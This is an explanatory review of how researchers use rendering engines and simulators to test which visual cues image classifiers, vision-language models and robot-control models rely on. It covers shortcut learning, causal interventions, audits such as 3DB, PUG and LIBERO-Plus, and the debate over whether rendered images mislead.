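# Using rendering engines to test which visual cues vision models rely on

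## Shortcuts, scene parameters and controlled changes

A rendering engine, or renderer, is software that computes an image from a description of a scene: the objects, their materials, the lights and the camera. Computer vision researchers use renderers to test vision models, which are programs trained on large collections of images to name or describe what an image shows. A model may reach the right answer using a cue that has little to do with the task. With a renderer, a tester can change one cue, keep the rest of the scene the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers disagree about whether these tests identify the cues a model relies on or only show how it reacts to rendered images.

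### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, and that fails when the two come apart. The usual example is a cow. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model that has learned to detect grass will label most of them correctly, and will fail on a cow that stands on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected many failures of this sort and argued that they share a root. In one of their cases, a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and each hospital's pneumonia rate then made for a reasonably good guess. (Geirhos and colleagues apply the word "shortcut" to the decision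 rule and call the cue a "shortcut feature".)

Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers usually split one collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other. Whatever accompanies cows in the training images therefore accompanies them in the test images too. Suppose a test set holds 500 photographs of cows, 475 of them on grass, and 500 of other animals, 475 of them on something else. A model that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass gets 950 of the 1,000 right, or 95%. A model that uses the animal's shape and errs on one image in twenty, whatever the ground, also scores 95%. More photographs with the same mix would not separate the two models. If every animal is shown on grass and then on sand, the grass detector drops to 50% while the shape model stays at 95%.

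Geirhos and colleagues produced the same effect with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with this arrangement but fell to random guessing on images without it, because it had learned location. At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Randomising the size of the objects would make the pixel rule fail, and moving them makes the location rule fail, but someone has to think of each change and make it.

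Collecting more photographs doesn't solve the problem, because cows usually are on grass. Finding photographs of cows on beaches doesn't cleanly solve it either. Those photographs tend to differ from the pasture ones in light, distance and viewpoint as well as in the ground, so a model's failure on them could come from any of these differences.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, gives a formal version of the definition. It separates the instructed task $T$, the visual information $U$ that the robot needs to carry it out, and an irrelevant visual cue $Z$. In training, $T$ and $Z$ share information ($I_{\text{train}}(T;Z) > 0$), so the cue predicts the task. The test swaps the cues, so that task A appears with the cue that accompanied task B in training, and vice versa. The score is the share of test episodes in which the robot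 attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instructed one. A high score is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a fall in accuracy, because a robot that was merely confused by unfamiliar images would not be especially likely to attempt that task.

### The models, and a current test of them

Four kinds of model come up in this field. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters across an image and combines their responses, layer by layer, into a label. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and computes, for each patch, how much weight to give every other patch. A vision-language model (VLM) joins a visual encoder, often a ViT, to a language model so it can give text answers to questions about an image. A world model predicts how an environment will look or change, often given the actions someone takes in it.

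A model's design affects which shortcuts it can take. The network in the star-and-moon experiment was fully connected, so every unit received every pixel, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut. VLMs have additional shortcuts because the question itself can reveal the answer. *GridVQA-X* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations of such models, describes "keyword shortcuts", in which a model maps a noun, colour or shape in the question to a likely answer and ignores the spatial relations in the picture. *PragMatch* (2026), a benchmark for VLMs, cites a 2025 experiment by Chi and colleagues in which models scored above chance on questions about diagrams with the diagrams removed.

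*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that shortcuts still matter in models much more capable than those in the early work. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

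In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts include images. The two largest types of error were misjudging position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text.

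Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam over-represents hard cases and its error rates don't describe everyday images. The exam also measures reliability and doesn't identify which cues a model uses. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, says the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. If a model counts the mugs correctly in one picture and miscounts them in the next, the cause might be the arrangement of the mugs, the steam, the background, or inconsistency between runs. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs pictures that differ in one known respect.

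### How a renderer makes an image

A scene description starts with meshes, nets of small triangles that give each object its form. A material specifies how a surface reflects light, including its colour, its roughness and whether it is metal or glass. Lighting comes either from individual lights, each with a position, colour and strength, or from a panoramic photograph that surrounds the scene and lights it from every side. The camera has a position, a direction and a focal length. Each of these adjustable quantities is a scene parameter. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for debugging vision models in which a user supplies the meshes and environments, then picks "controls", such as rotation, zoom or a new surface texture, for the software to vary. Some controls change the scene before rendering, and others alter the finished image.

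The renderer then works out how much light reaches the camera through each pixel. For a point $p$ on a surface, the light that leaves in direction $\omega_o$ is

$$L_o(p,\omega_o) = L_e(p,\omega_o) + \int_\Omega f_r(p,\omega_i,\omega_o)\, L_i(p,\omega_i)\,(\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

Here $L_e$ is light that the surface emits itself. The integral adds up the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface, weighted by the material's reflectance $f_r$ and by the angle at which the light strikes (the vector $n$ points straight out of the surface). The equation is hard to solve because the arriving light has usually left some other surface, where the same equation applies, and so on.

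Path tracing deals with this by random sampling. The program sends a ray from the camera through a pixel, finds the surface it hits, picks a random direction for the bounce, and continues until the path reaches a light or the program ends the path. It then averages the results of many such paths to estimate the pixel's true value. This procedure produces soft shadows, reflections and the red tint that a red wall casts on a white floor. It is slow, though, and leaves grain in the image. Halving the grain takes four times as many paths.

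Game engines have to draw a frame in about a sixtieth of a second, so most of them take a different route, called rasterisation. They project each triangle onto the screen and colour its pixels with a formula that counts mainly the light coming straight from the lamps. Shadows and reflections need separate tricks. One common method builds reflections out of pixels already on the screen, so an object outside the frame leaves no reflection. (Newer engines add some ray tracing, and the line between the two methods has blurred.)

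Rendering speed affects which audits are practical. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) used Mitsuba 3, a physically based research renderer, to make 5,500 images of 500 by 500 pixels. This took about ten hours on one data-centre graphics processor, or about 6.5 seconds an image. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) produced 272,000 images with ThreeDWorld, a simulation platform that runs on a game engine. An audit of how a model handles mirrors probably needs a physically based renderer, even though it is slower. The speed of a game engine is more useful for an audit like that of Ruiz and colleagues, which turned 92 objects through a full circle in 15-degree steps under 27 kinds of lighting.

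A physics engine simulates how a scene changes over time. It gives objects properties that no single image shows, such as mass, friction and elasticity. At each small time step, it computes the forces, finds the collisions, and updates positions and speeds. The renderer then draws each step as a frame of video. An auditor can also change gravity or make a ball heavier without changing how anything looks in the first frame.

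### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

A renderer $R$ turns a complete scene description $z$ into an image $x = R(z)$, and a model $f$ then makes the prediction $f(R(z))$. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) set the problem up this way in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, where $R$ can be a camera as well as a renderer. A photograph also comes from a scene, but the scene's complete description $z$ is not available.

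For an audit, it helps to split $z$ into $a$, the factor under test (say, the ground beneath the animal), and $u$, everything else. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. This notation distinguishes the three levels quite clearly.

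Association concerns $P(y \mid a)$, the share of images with ground $a$ for which the model outputs $y$, in a collection of unaltered images. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the shape model outputs "cow" for 90.5% of the pictures with grass and 9.5% of the others, even though it doesn't use grass to decide. The gap exists only because the cows in the collection tend to be on grass.

Intervention concerns $P(y \mid do(a))$, where the tester sets the ground to $a$ whatever the animal. The two quantities differ only in how they weight the rest of the scene:

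$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_u P(y \mid a,u)\,P(u \mid a) \qquad P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(y \mid a,u)\,P(u)$$

Unlike the right-hand quantity, the left-hand one reflects the usual association between grass and cows. Pearl shows that observational data can sometimes yield the right-hand quantity, given assumptions about what causes what. The most direct way is to record the factors that influence both $a$ and $y$ and average over them, which is hard to do for photographs. His "do-calculus" sometimes provides another way when some of those factors are unrecorded, but it also requires an assumed causal model. With a renderer, the auditor draws $u$ independently of $a$. The shape model then outputs "cow" half the time on either grass or sand, so the ground has no effect. The grass detector outputs "cow" 100% of the time on grass and 0% of the time on sand.

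A counterfactual question is about one particular case. For example, if a model output "cow" for an image of an animal on grass, what would it have output had the ground been sand? Pearl writes such questions as $P(y_a \mid a', y')$, the probability of $y$ under $a$ given that $a'$ and $y'$ actually occurred. He points out that experiments on people can't answer them, since a patient who took a drug cannot go back and not take it. With a rendered scene, the auditor can keep $u$, replace $a'$ with $a$, render again, and compare $f(R(a',u))$ with $f(R(a,u))$. Comparing case by case also shows changes that cancel out in an average. If sand turned ten answers from "cow" to "not cow" and ten others the opposite way, the average effect would be zero although twenty answers had changed.

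The pair is exact only if $u$ includes the random seed, which fixes the "random" paths a path tracer follows. A different seed also changes the grain, which might change the output of a model that is nearly undecided between two answers. Esfahani and colleagues hold the seed and the nuisance factors (those that should not affect the correct answer) constant within each pair. They also plan to record the software versions, hardware type, sampling settings and image processing, any of which could alter pixels. With all of this fixed, the second image is what the renderer would have produced under the other value of $a$, so nothing has to be estimated. The measured effect is exact for this model and this renderer, but a real beach might have a different effect, a problem researchers discuss as the sim-to-real gap.

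Counterfactuals are harder to compute for a given photograph than for a rendered scene. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that Pearl's framework requires a fully specified causal model to compute a counterfactual for an individual case. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of generative models, describes the usual three steps: infer the unobserved background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable in question, and compute the new outcome. An auditor working with a rendered scene can skip the first step because they specified the scene themselves, but a photographed scene must first be recovered from the image. Jain and colleagues used tools for both situations. Redner, a renderer, draws an image directly from scene parameters, while a system called 3D-SDN "de-renders" an existing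 image into an estimated scene description, then renders it again after the change. If the estimate is wrong about the sun's position, for example, the new image shows the effect of the change on a different scene from the one photographed.

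## The case for auditing with rendered scenes

Rendered audits are meant to address the problem with the cows on beaches, which is that photographs rarely differ in only one respect. *PUG* (2023), which introduces several image collections made with the game engine Unreal Engine, gives the example of NICO++, a collection of real photographs of objects in different settings. Every picture has its own background, so either the object or the background could have caused an error. The PUG researchers instead put the same 3D elephant on a road and then in a museum. If a model recognises it only on the road, they argue, the change of background caused the failure.

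Other researchers have gained some control by editing photographs, for example by pasting an object onto a new background. Leclerc and colleagues object that such edits take a lot of work and tend to leave artefacts. With a renderer, an auditor changes the scene before producing the image, so the shadows and reflections change too. The auditor can also test combinations of conditions. A real object can be distant, tilted and badly lit at once, and an auditor can render each condition alone and then all of them together. In one test by Leclerc and colleagues, a model that usually recognised an orange at double zoom failed when the orange was shown at that zoom against a particular mountain scene. Separate tests of zoom and background would have missed this failure.

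The scene description also supplies exact labels. *ESI-Bench* (2026), a simulated test of how well agents gather spatial evidence, depends on facts such as how full a container is or whether two objects touch. Labelling these in real scenes often takes extra sensors or manual inspection, whereas the simulator already stores them. Esfahani and colleagues can even mark the region where a missing shadow should fall. *ESI-Bench* uses simulation to identify failures that would be hard to isolate anywhere else, and does not claim that scores in a simulator carry over directly to real robots.

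### An audit with 3DB

A 3DB user supplies the objects and environments, picks the controls, and then sets a range for each control. These choices define a search space that soon becomes too large to render in full, so a search policy determines which combinations to try. A grid policy tries regularly spaced values, while a user who wants the worst cases can write a policy that moves towards failures.

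Next, the user loads the model. 3DB renders each chosen scene, runs the model on the image and logs the prediction with the scene's settings. A dashboard displays the failures and can plot accuracy against any two controls. One image with a complex background took about 15 seconds to render, but Leclerc and colleagues reached about 100 images a second in their main experiments by spreading the work over many processors.

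The audit tested a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The model labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. The first test, before anything was varied, used objects from 16 classes rendered in easy poses on plain white. The model recognised the lemon and the baseball every time, but the bowl only 17.5% of the time and the mug 13.4%. It recognised 84% of bowls and 42% of mugs in ImageNet photographs. Several later experiments use the mug, so their results concern an object that the model usually missed even under easy conditions.

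The first background study placed the 16 objects in 20 environments, at random positions, angles and sizes. Background mattered much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball. In some environments, accuracy was low for nearly every object. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard.

Leclerc and colleagues then rendered the mug alone in 408 environments. The model did best in environments tagged "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst in those tagged "indoor", "city" and "building". If it relied on familiar surroundings, it should have done best indoors, where people keep mugs. The best and worst cases suggested that clutter was the problem. To check, they ran an edge-detection filter over each background and used the average brightness of the result as a measure of complexity. Accuracy fell as complexity rose.

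This is good evidence against the simple context explanation, because the model did well in the places where it should have failed if that explanation were right. The evidence for clutter is weaker, because the researchers measured clutter in 408 backgrounds that also differ in lighting and other ways, rather than varying it deliberately. Context may still have had some influence. The second most common answer for the mug was "birdhouse" beside a pond and "traffic light" on a pavement, though neither scene contained such an object.

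### From a heatmap to coffee in the mug

3DB can record which point on an object's surface each pixel shows. Leclerc and colleagues used these records to colour each part of an object by the model's accuracy on images where that part was visible. The heatmaps confirmed that unusual viewpoints hurt accuracy, especially for irregular objects like the drill. They also showed that the model did worse on the mug when its inside was visible.

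A view of the inside is also a view from above, so the heatmap couldn't separate the effect of the viewpoint from the effect of the mug's contents. The researchers looked through ImageNet and noticed that its mugs usually contain coffee. They guessed that an empty mug was harder to recognise because the model used coffee as a cue.

3DB had no control for liquids, so the researchers wrote one. A custom control is a function that takes a scene and some settings and returns a changed scene. This one took proportions of water, milk and coffee and filled the mug with the mixture, using a Blender shader (a small program that determines how a surface looks) to make it look right. They ran a grid search using only viewpoints that showed the inside of the mug, and compared the model's answers across the mixtures at each viewpoint.

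The model gave the mug the same label for every mixture of coffee, water and milk at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to choose "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. As the share of water or milk grew, its labels shifted towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". One author got from the initial guess to this result in less than a day.

The viewpoint stayed fixed in each comparison, so the change of liquid must have changed the answer, but the reason is less certain. The guess about training photographs fits the results, but coffee is also darker than milk or water and may make the rim stand out. An auditor could control for darkness by filling the mug with something as dark as coffee that people don't keep in mugs, such as navy paint. The 20.7% figure is also strict, because a single changed answer among all the mixtures counts against a viewpoint. If a model's confidence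 in its answer is already low, the answer will change easily.

Leclerc and colleagues used the same workflow to swap objects' textures and re-created some of the rendered scenes in a real room to check the model's answers there.

### Searching through poses

In an earlier audit, *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) focused on an object's position and rotation. They bought about a hundred 3D models of vehicles and street objects, kept the 30 best, and rendered them against a plain background so that the surroundings gave no clues to the object's identity. On 36 ordinary views of each object, the classifier Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet photographs, so poor renders alone can't explain its later failures.

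They then drew poses at random: any rotation, and any position within the camera's view up to a set distance. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in 3.09% of poses. Changing the light made little difference. This figure describes the whole space of poses and says little about error rates on a road, since uniform sampling gives a distant, upside-down bus as much weight as a bus driving towards the camera. (The correct answers came mostly from objects near the camera.)

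A second experiment is more informative about ordinary use. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses that the model had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 degrees of roll or 10 degrees of yaw, and moving the object two pixels sideways could also cause one.

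They also tested whether other networks failed on the same poses. Of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified, AlexNet got 99.9% wrong, ResNet-50 99.4%, and YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, 75.5%. But AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses of these objects wrong, so knowing that Inception-v3 had failed on a pose was almost no help in predicting whether AlexNet would.

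Adding renders of 30 objects in difficult poses to AlexNet's training data cut its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects held out of training, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise particular objects from many sides, but hardly any of this carried over to new objects. An auditor can use a renderer to find this out because it can supply the same range of poses for both groups.

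### Comparing two models fairly

Ruiz and colleagues tested whether transformers or convolutional networks cope better with changes in a scene. They compared Swin, a transformer, with ConvNext, a convolutional network whose design and training closely follow those of recent transformers. They used five pairs of these networks, with the two in each pair matched in size and nearly equal in accuracy on photographs.

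Plain accuracy on renders would not have answered the question, because one network might simply handle rendered images better. The small versions, for example, scored 83.1% (ConvNext) and 83.2% (Swin) on ImageNet photographs, but 27.7% and 22.1% on the full set of renders. Ruiz and colleagues therefore began with a reference condition $\tilde\theta$ that makes an object easy to recognise. They counted only the scenes that a network got right there, and asked how many of those answers survived a change to condition $\theta$:

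$$C_f(\theta) = P\big(f(x_\theta) = y \,\big|\, f(x_{\tilde\theta}) = y\big)$$

Here $x_\theta$ is the rendered image under condition $\theta$ and $y$ is the correct label. They call this the proportion of conserved correct predictions, and count a prediction as correct if the right label is among the network's top five.

Suppose model A recognises 90 of 100 objects from the front and 63 of those 90 from above, while model B recognises 60 from the front and 45 of those 60 from above. A has more correct answers from above, but it keeps only 70% of its correct answers from the front, and B keeps 75%. Comparing these percentages removes much of the penalty for handling renders badly in general, but the comparison still isn't perfectly fair because B's 60 objects may be the easy ones.

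By this measure, ConvNext was usually more robust than Swin to changes of viewpoint and, in three of the five size pairings, to shrinking the object. Swin did slightly better when another object blocked the view, and its advantage was clearest at the highest level of blocking. Both were more robust when the networks were larger or trained on more data. The best network, a large ConvNext, kept about 73% of its correct answers when the camera moved directly overhead.

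Ruiz and colleagues also used two kinds of rotation to separate the effects of pose and lighting. Moving the camera around an object changes both the side in view and how light falls on it, since the camera may end up facing a window. Turning the object in front of a fixed camera changes its pose under the same lighting. ConvNext's lead was smaller when the object turned, which suggests that part of its lead when the camera moved came from handling lighting better.

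### All combinations, or one factor at a time

The PUG: Animals collection contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Rendering them took about an hour on 64 graphics processors. Because the set is complete, researchers can choose exactly which combinations a network trains on. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds reached 80% accuracy on the other 14, while one trained on only 30 did significantly worse on the rest.

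PUG: ImageNet has 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes and more settings for most factors. Rendering every combination would produce about 6.6 billion images and take more than three years on the same 64 processors. The PUG researchers varied one factor at a time, so they needed only 88,328 images but learned nothing about how the factors combine. They tested 11 models, five of which appear here. Each figure is the percentage of images the model labelled correctly, and "camera" means moving the camera sideways around the object.

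| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 45.6 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

Across the 11 models, the researchers found no significant relationship between accuracy on photographs and accuracy under these changes. Light was the hardest factor for every model. These are plain accuracies, so they mix sensitivity to a factor with difficulty recognising the rendered objects at all. Ruiz and colleagues designed their measure to avoid this problem. Comparing columns is safer than relying on the absolute numbers, but the comparison also depends on how extreme the chosen light levels and textures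 were.

Another collection, PUG: SPAR, uses exact labels to find the stage at which a vision-language model fails. In an older benchmark, models choose between captions such as "the horse eating the grass" and "the grass eating the horse", which anyone can do without the picture. PUG: SPAR puts an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, or the reverse, so both captions are plausible. It begins with easier questions about the background and about single animals. The ten models scored between 46.7% and 52.0%, where guessing gives 50%, when asked whether a single animal stood on the left or the right. An inability to process rendered images is unlikely to explain these scores, because most of the models recognised the backgrounds.

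### Current tools

All of these results describe models from 2023 or earlier, but the tools have since developed further. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts that vision models need synthetic training data less than they once did, because they now learn so much from unlabelled photographs. But it argues that simulation remains essential for evaluation, since it offers controlled, unusual scenes with exact labels. LychSim runs on Unreal Engine 5, and researchers can control it with short Python commands without knowing how the engine works. Its labels also cover what the camera can't see, such as the full outline of a bicycle behind a pedestrian and how much of it is hidden.

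One demonstration of LychSim automates the search for failures in Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images. A small program proposes a camera position around an object, LychSim renders the view, and Segment Anything outlines the object. The program receives a higher reward the less this outline overlaps with the exact one, and it uses the reward to adjust its next proposals. It found failures even with common objects in simple surroundings. This kind of search is good at finding bad viewpoints, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how often they occur, because it looks for them on purpose.

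LychSim also lets language models build scenes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 furnished rooms from written specifications, inspected them from several cameras and corrected mistakes such as a vase hanging in mid-air. Some layouts still contained colliding objects. An auditor who delegates this work has to check the scenes, or the vision model being tested may fail on a picture that makes no physical sense.

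Other recent tools concentrate on spatial reasoning. *InfiniBench* (2025) automatically generates 3D scenes, with complexity set by the user, to diagnose errors in vision-language models. *SpaRRTa* (2026) uses Unreal Engine 5 to test whether vision models identify where one object lies relative to another, from the viewpoint of the camera or of a person in the scene. It leaves out arrangements near the boundary between two answers, so that ambiguous labels can't cause errors.

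### Audits of recent models

*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Blender to test how well 16 open vision-language models, GPT-4o-mini and the object detector YOLO11x detect a person at a distance. It rendered a single figure in three outdoor settings, from 32 directions and in four kinds of light, at 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres. The distances match a surveillance standard that specifies how many pixels per metre a human viewer needs for a given task. The seven larger open models averaged 84.7% at the shortest distance and 71.8% at the longest, while YOLO11x fell from 73.9% to 50.3%.

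Distance didn't affect every model this way. The two versions of Gemma 3n scored about as well at 23 metres as at 5.4. High accuracy could be misleading. Gemma 3 4B had the highest accuracy at 5.4 metres (94.7%) but a macro-F1 of only 50.4. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the two possible answers, so the model must have done very badly on the rarer one, probably "no person visible". A model that nearly always answers "yes" will look robust to any factor. The audit left out models with more than about 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't cover the strongest current systems.

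The most thorough recent audit, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested ten vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. It varied seven factors in simulated tasks: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the light, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. One of the best models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of the unchanged tasks. Its success rate fell only to 92.4% with new backgrounds and 85.8% with new light, but to 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% with a new starting pose. The models were trained on the same kind of simulated scene, so the audit can examine which cues they use there without introducing an unfamiliar type of image.

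Fei and colleagues suspected that models with a second camera on the robot's wrist had only small drops in success under new light because the close-up view changed little. When they blacked out the main camera, three such models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera lost 27.1 points under new light, compared with 11.3 for the version with it.

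Fei and colleagues also tested two kinds of layout change separately. Adding distracting objects only slightly reduced several models' performance, but moving the target object reduced it sharply. They concluded that the models had memorised where the target usually was, much as the star-and-moon network had learned location. That is plausible, though a moved object also requires a different arm movement, which a model might get wrong even after finding the object.

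Their test of instructions produced stronger evidence, because it showed that OpenVLA-OFT's apparent robustness to rewording came from ignoring the instructions. Rewording had lowered its score by only 15.6 points. When they deleted the instruction altogether, its performance on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models tended to carry out the original task anyway, and success fell almost to zero.

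*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) refines earlier controls by varying the light's colour, its direction, highlights and cast shadows separately, and by replacing surface textures without changing the shape of anything in the scene.

Newer models also do much better on the same audit. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across the LIBERO-Plus changes, 2.1 points above the next best model. Its model reaches 96.2% with new starting poses, the factor that hurt OpenVLA-OFT most, but changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remain a weakness. Its 91.2% on reworded instructions is harder to interpret, because a model that ignores the instruction can also score well on that test. An auditor would have to repeat the tomato sauce experiment to find out whether this model follows the instruction.

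## The case that rendered images mislead

A rendered audit compares a model's answers on images that no camera took. Rendered images and photographs have different regularities. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes how each camera leaves its own faint noise pattern in its pictures, which investigators use to expose forgeries. A renderer leaves no such pattern unless someone simulates it. Rendered images may also have sharper edges than a lens would produce, and more uniform surfaces.

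Replacing a road with a museum made a model stop recognising a rendered elephant, but sceptics doubt that the same change would have the same effect in a photograph. The rendered elephant may already have been hard for the model to recognise, so that any further change was enough to change its answer. This would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the background) depends on another (the renderer). An audit with only one renderer can't detect it.

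### Changing the renderer

Chen, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) describe a severe version of this problem in *VoLo*. While choosing a simulator for robot tasks, they tested detection and outlining tools trained almost entirely on real images. In scenes from MuJoCo, a physics engine with fairly simple graphics, the detector GroundingDINO often found nothing, or the wrong object, when asked to find a mug, a plate or a basket. Two versions of Segment Anything outlined the wrong object or none. Molmo2, which points at objects, tended to point at the centre of the picture. The same tools worked on path-traced scenes from another simulator, Isaac Sim.

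Chen and colleagues blame the renderer because the failures recurred on several MuJoCo benchmarks with different objects. Their inference is reasonable, but they give no failure rates for these tools and did not render the same scene with both renderers. Their result also matters less for LIBERO-Plus, the robot audit by Fei and colleagues, because the models in that audit had learned from the same kind of simulated scene.

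*Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) measures a related problem in how researchers evaluate programs that turn text into 3D scenes. Researchers often grade these programs by rendering a scene and using a model such as CLIP or BLIP-2 to score how well the image fits the text. With the scenes held fixed, moving the camera from overhead to eye level changed BLIP-2's score by 168% and the CLIP scores by 21% to 39%. Changing either resolution or focal length changed the CLIP-type scores by roughly 7% to 20%. An auditor usually picks such settings once and doesn't revisit them. Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, though, because camera angle, focal length and lighting also affect what a person can see.

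Driving simulators also produce different results from one another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems would leave their lane. On average, only 47% of the failures they found with one simulator recurred in the other two. Unfamiliar graphics can't be the whole explanation, because all three systems had trained on driving data from all three simulators. The simulators also differ in their physics, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rendering alone. The criterion was also strict, since a failure counted only if it recurred in all five repeat runs.

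There is some evidence against this view. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026), which tests how much common sense robot-control models retain, put real backgrounds behind simulated scenes and adjusted the objects' textures to resemble photographs. These changes had only a limited effect. Questions about colour and shape remained easier than questions about emotion, and the strongest model remained the strongest. Comparisons between categories or models may therefore hold when appearance changes, even if absolute scores don't.

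### A few objects stand in for a class

An auditor who wants to know how a model handles bowls has to obtain a 3D bowl, and good ones are scarce. Leclerc and colleagues collected 19 objects for the background study described earlier, so most of their classes had only one. For eight of the 16 classes, the table sets the results of their first test, on plain white, beside the model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class:

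| Class | Rendered object (%) | ImageNet photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 |

Photographs contain clutter and awkward angles, so a clean render should usually be easier to recognize, and for six of these classes it was. But the rendered bowl scored 66.5 points lower than photographs of bowls. The cause could be this particular bowl, the way the renderer drew it, or the white background. An auditor can't correct for rendering by adding a fixed number of points to every score, because renders score higher than photographs for some classes and lower for others.

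More renders of the same bowl don't help. Suppose an auditor has $k$ randomly chosen objects from a class and renders each one $m$ times. If accuracy varies between objects with standard deviation $\sigma$, and single answers vary around an object's own accuracy with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the class average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{s^2}{km}}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $m$ grows. *PUG* has 724 objects for 151 classes in its ImageNet collection, or about five per class. If $\sigma$ were 25 points, the standard error would stay above 11 points however many images the researchers rendered. The real error is probably larger, because auditors don't sample objects at random but take those that are for sale or easy to scan. The PUG researchers also warn that the objects in this collection vary significantly in quality.

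Scanning objects also introduces errors. Leclerc and colleagues scanned some of their objects, and they note that the usual method can't capture how metallic or reflective a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. A scanned kettle might therefore carry highlights from the room where it was scanned into every new scene, and those highlights would stay in place when the auditor moved the lamp. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the materials by hand to reduce this problem. They later found 85% agreement between the model's results on renders and on matching photographs, but the photographs showed the same few objects, so this is little evidence about other objects.

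### Scenes that never occur

Because PUG: Animals contains every combination of its factors, it includes a white shark with grass-textured skin in a library. A model that fails on this picture may still recognise sharks well.

Accuracy on rendered scenes can differ from accuracy in use because each is an average over a different mix of scenes. Let $c(z)$ be 1 if the model is right about scene $z$ and 0 if it is wrong. An audit measures $\sum_z q(z)\,c(z)$, where $q$ is the mix of scenes the auditor rendered. A user cares about $\sum_z p(z)\,c(z)$, where $p$ is the mix of scenes the model will be used on. Suppose an auditor renders a penguin in 64 places, only four of which a penguin might plausibly visit. If the model is right in those four and in half of the other 60, it scores 34 out of 64, or 53%, although it would never fail in use.

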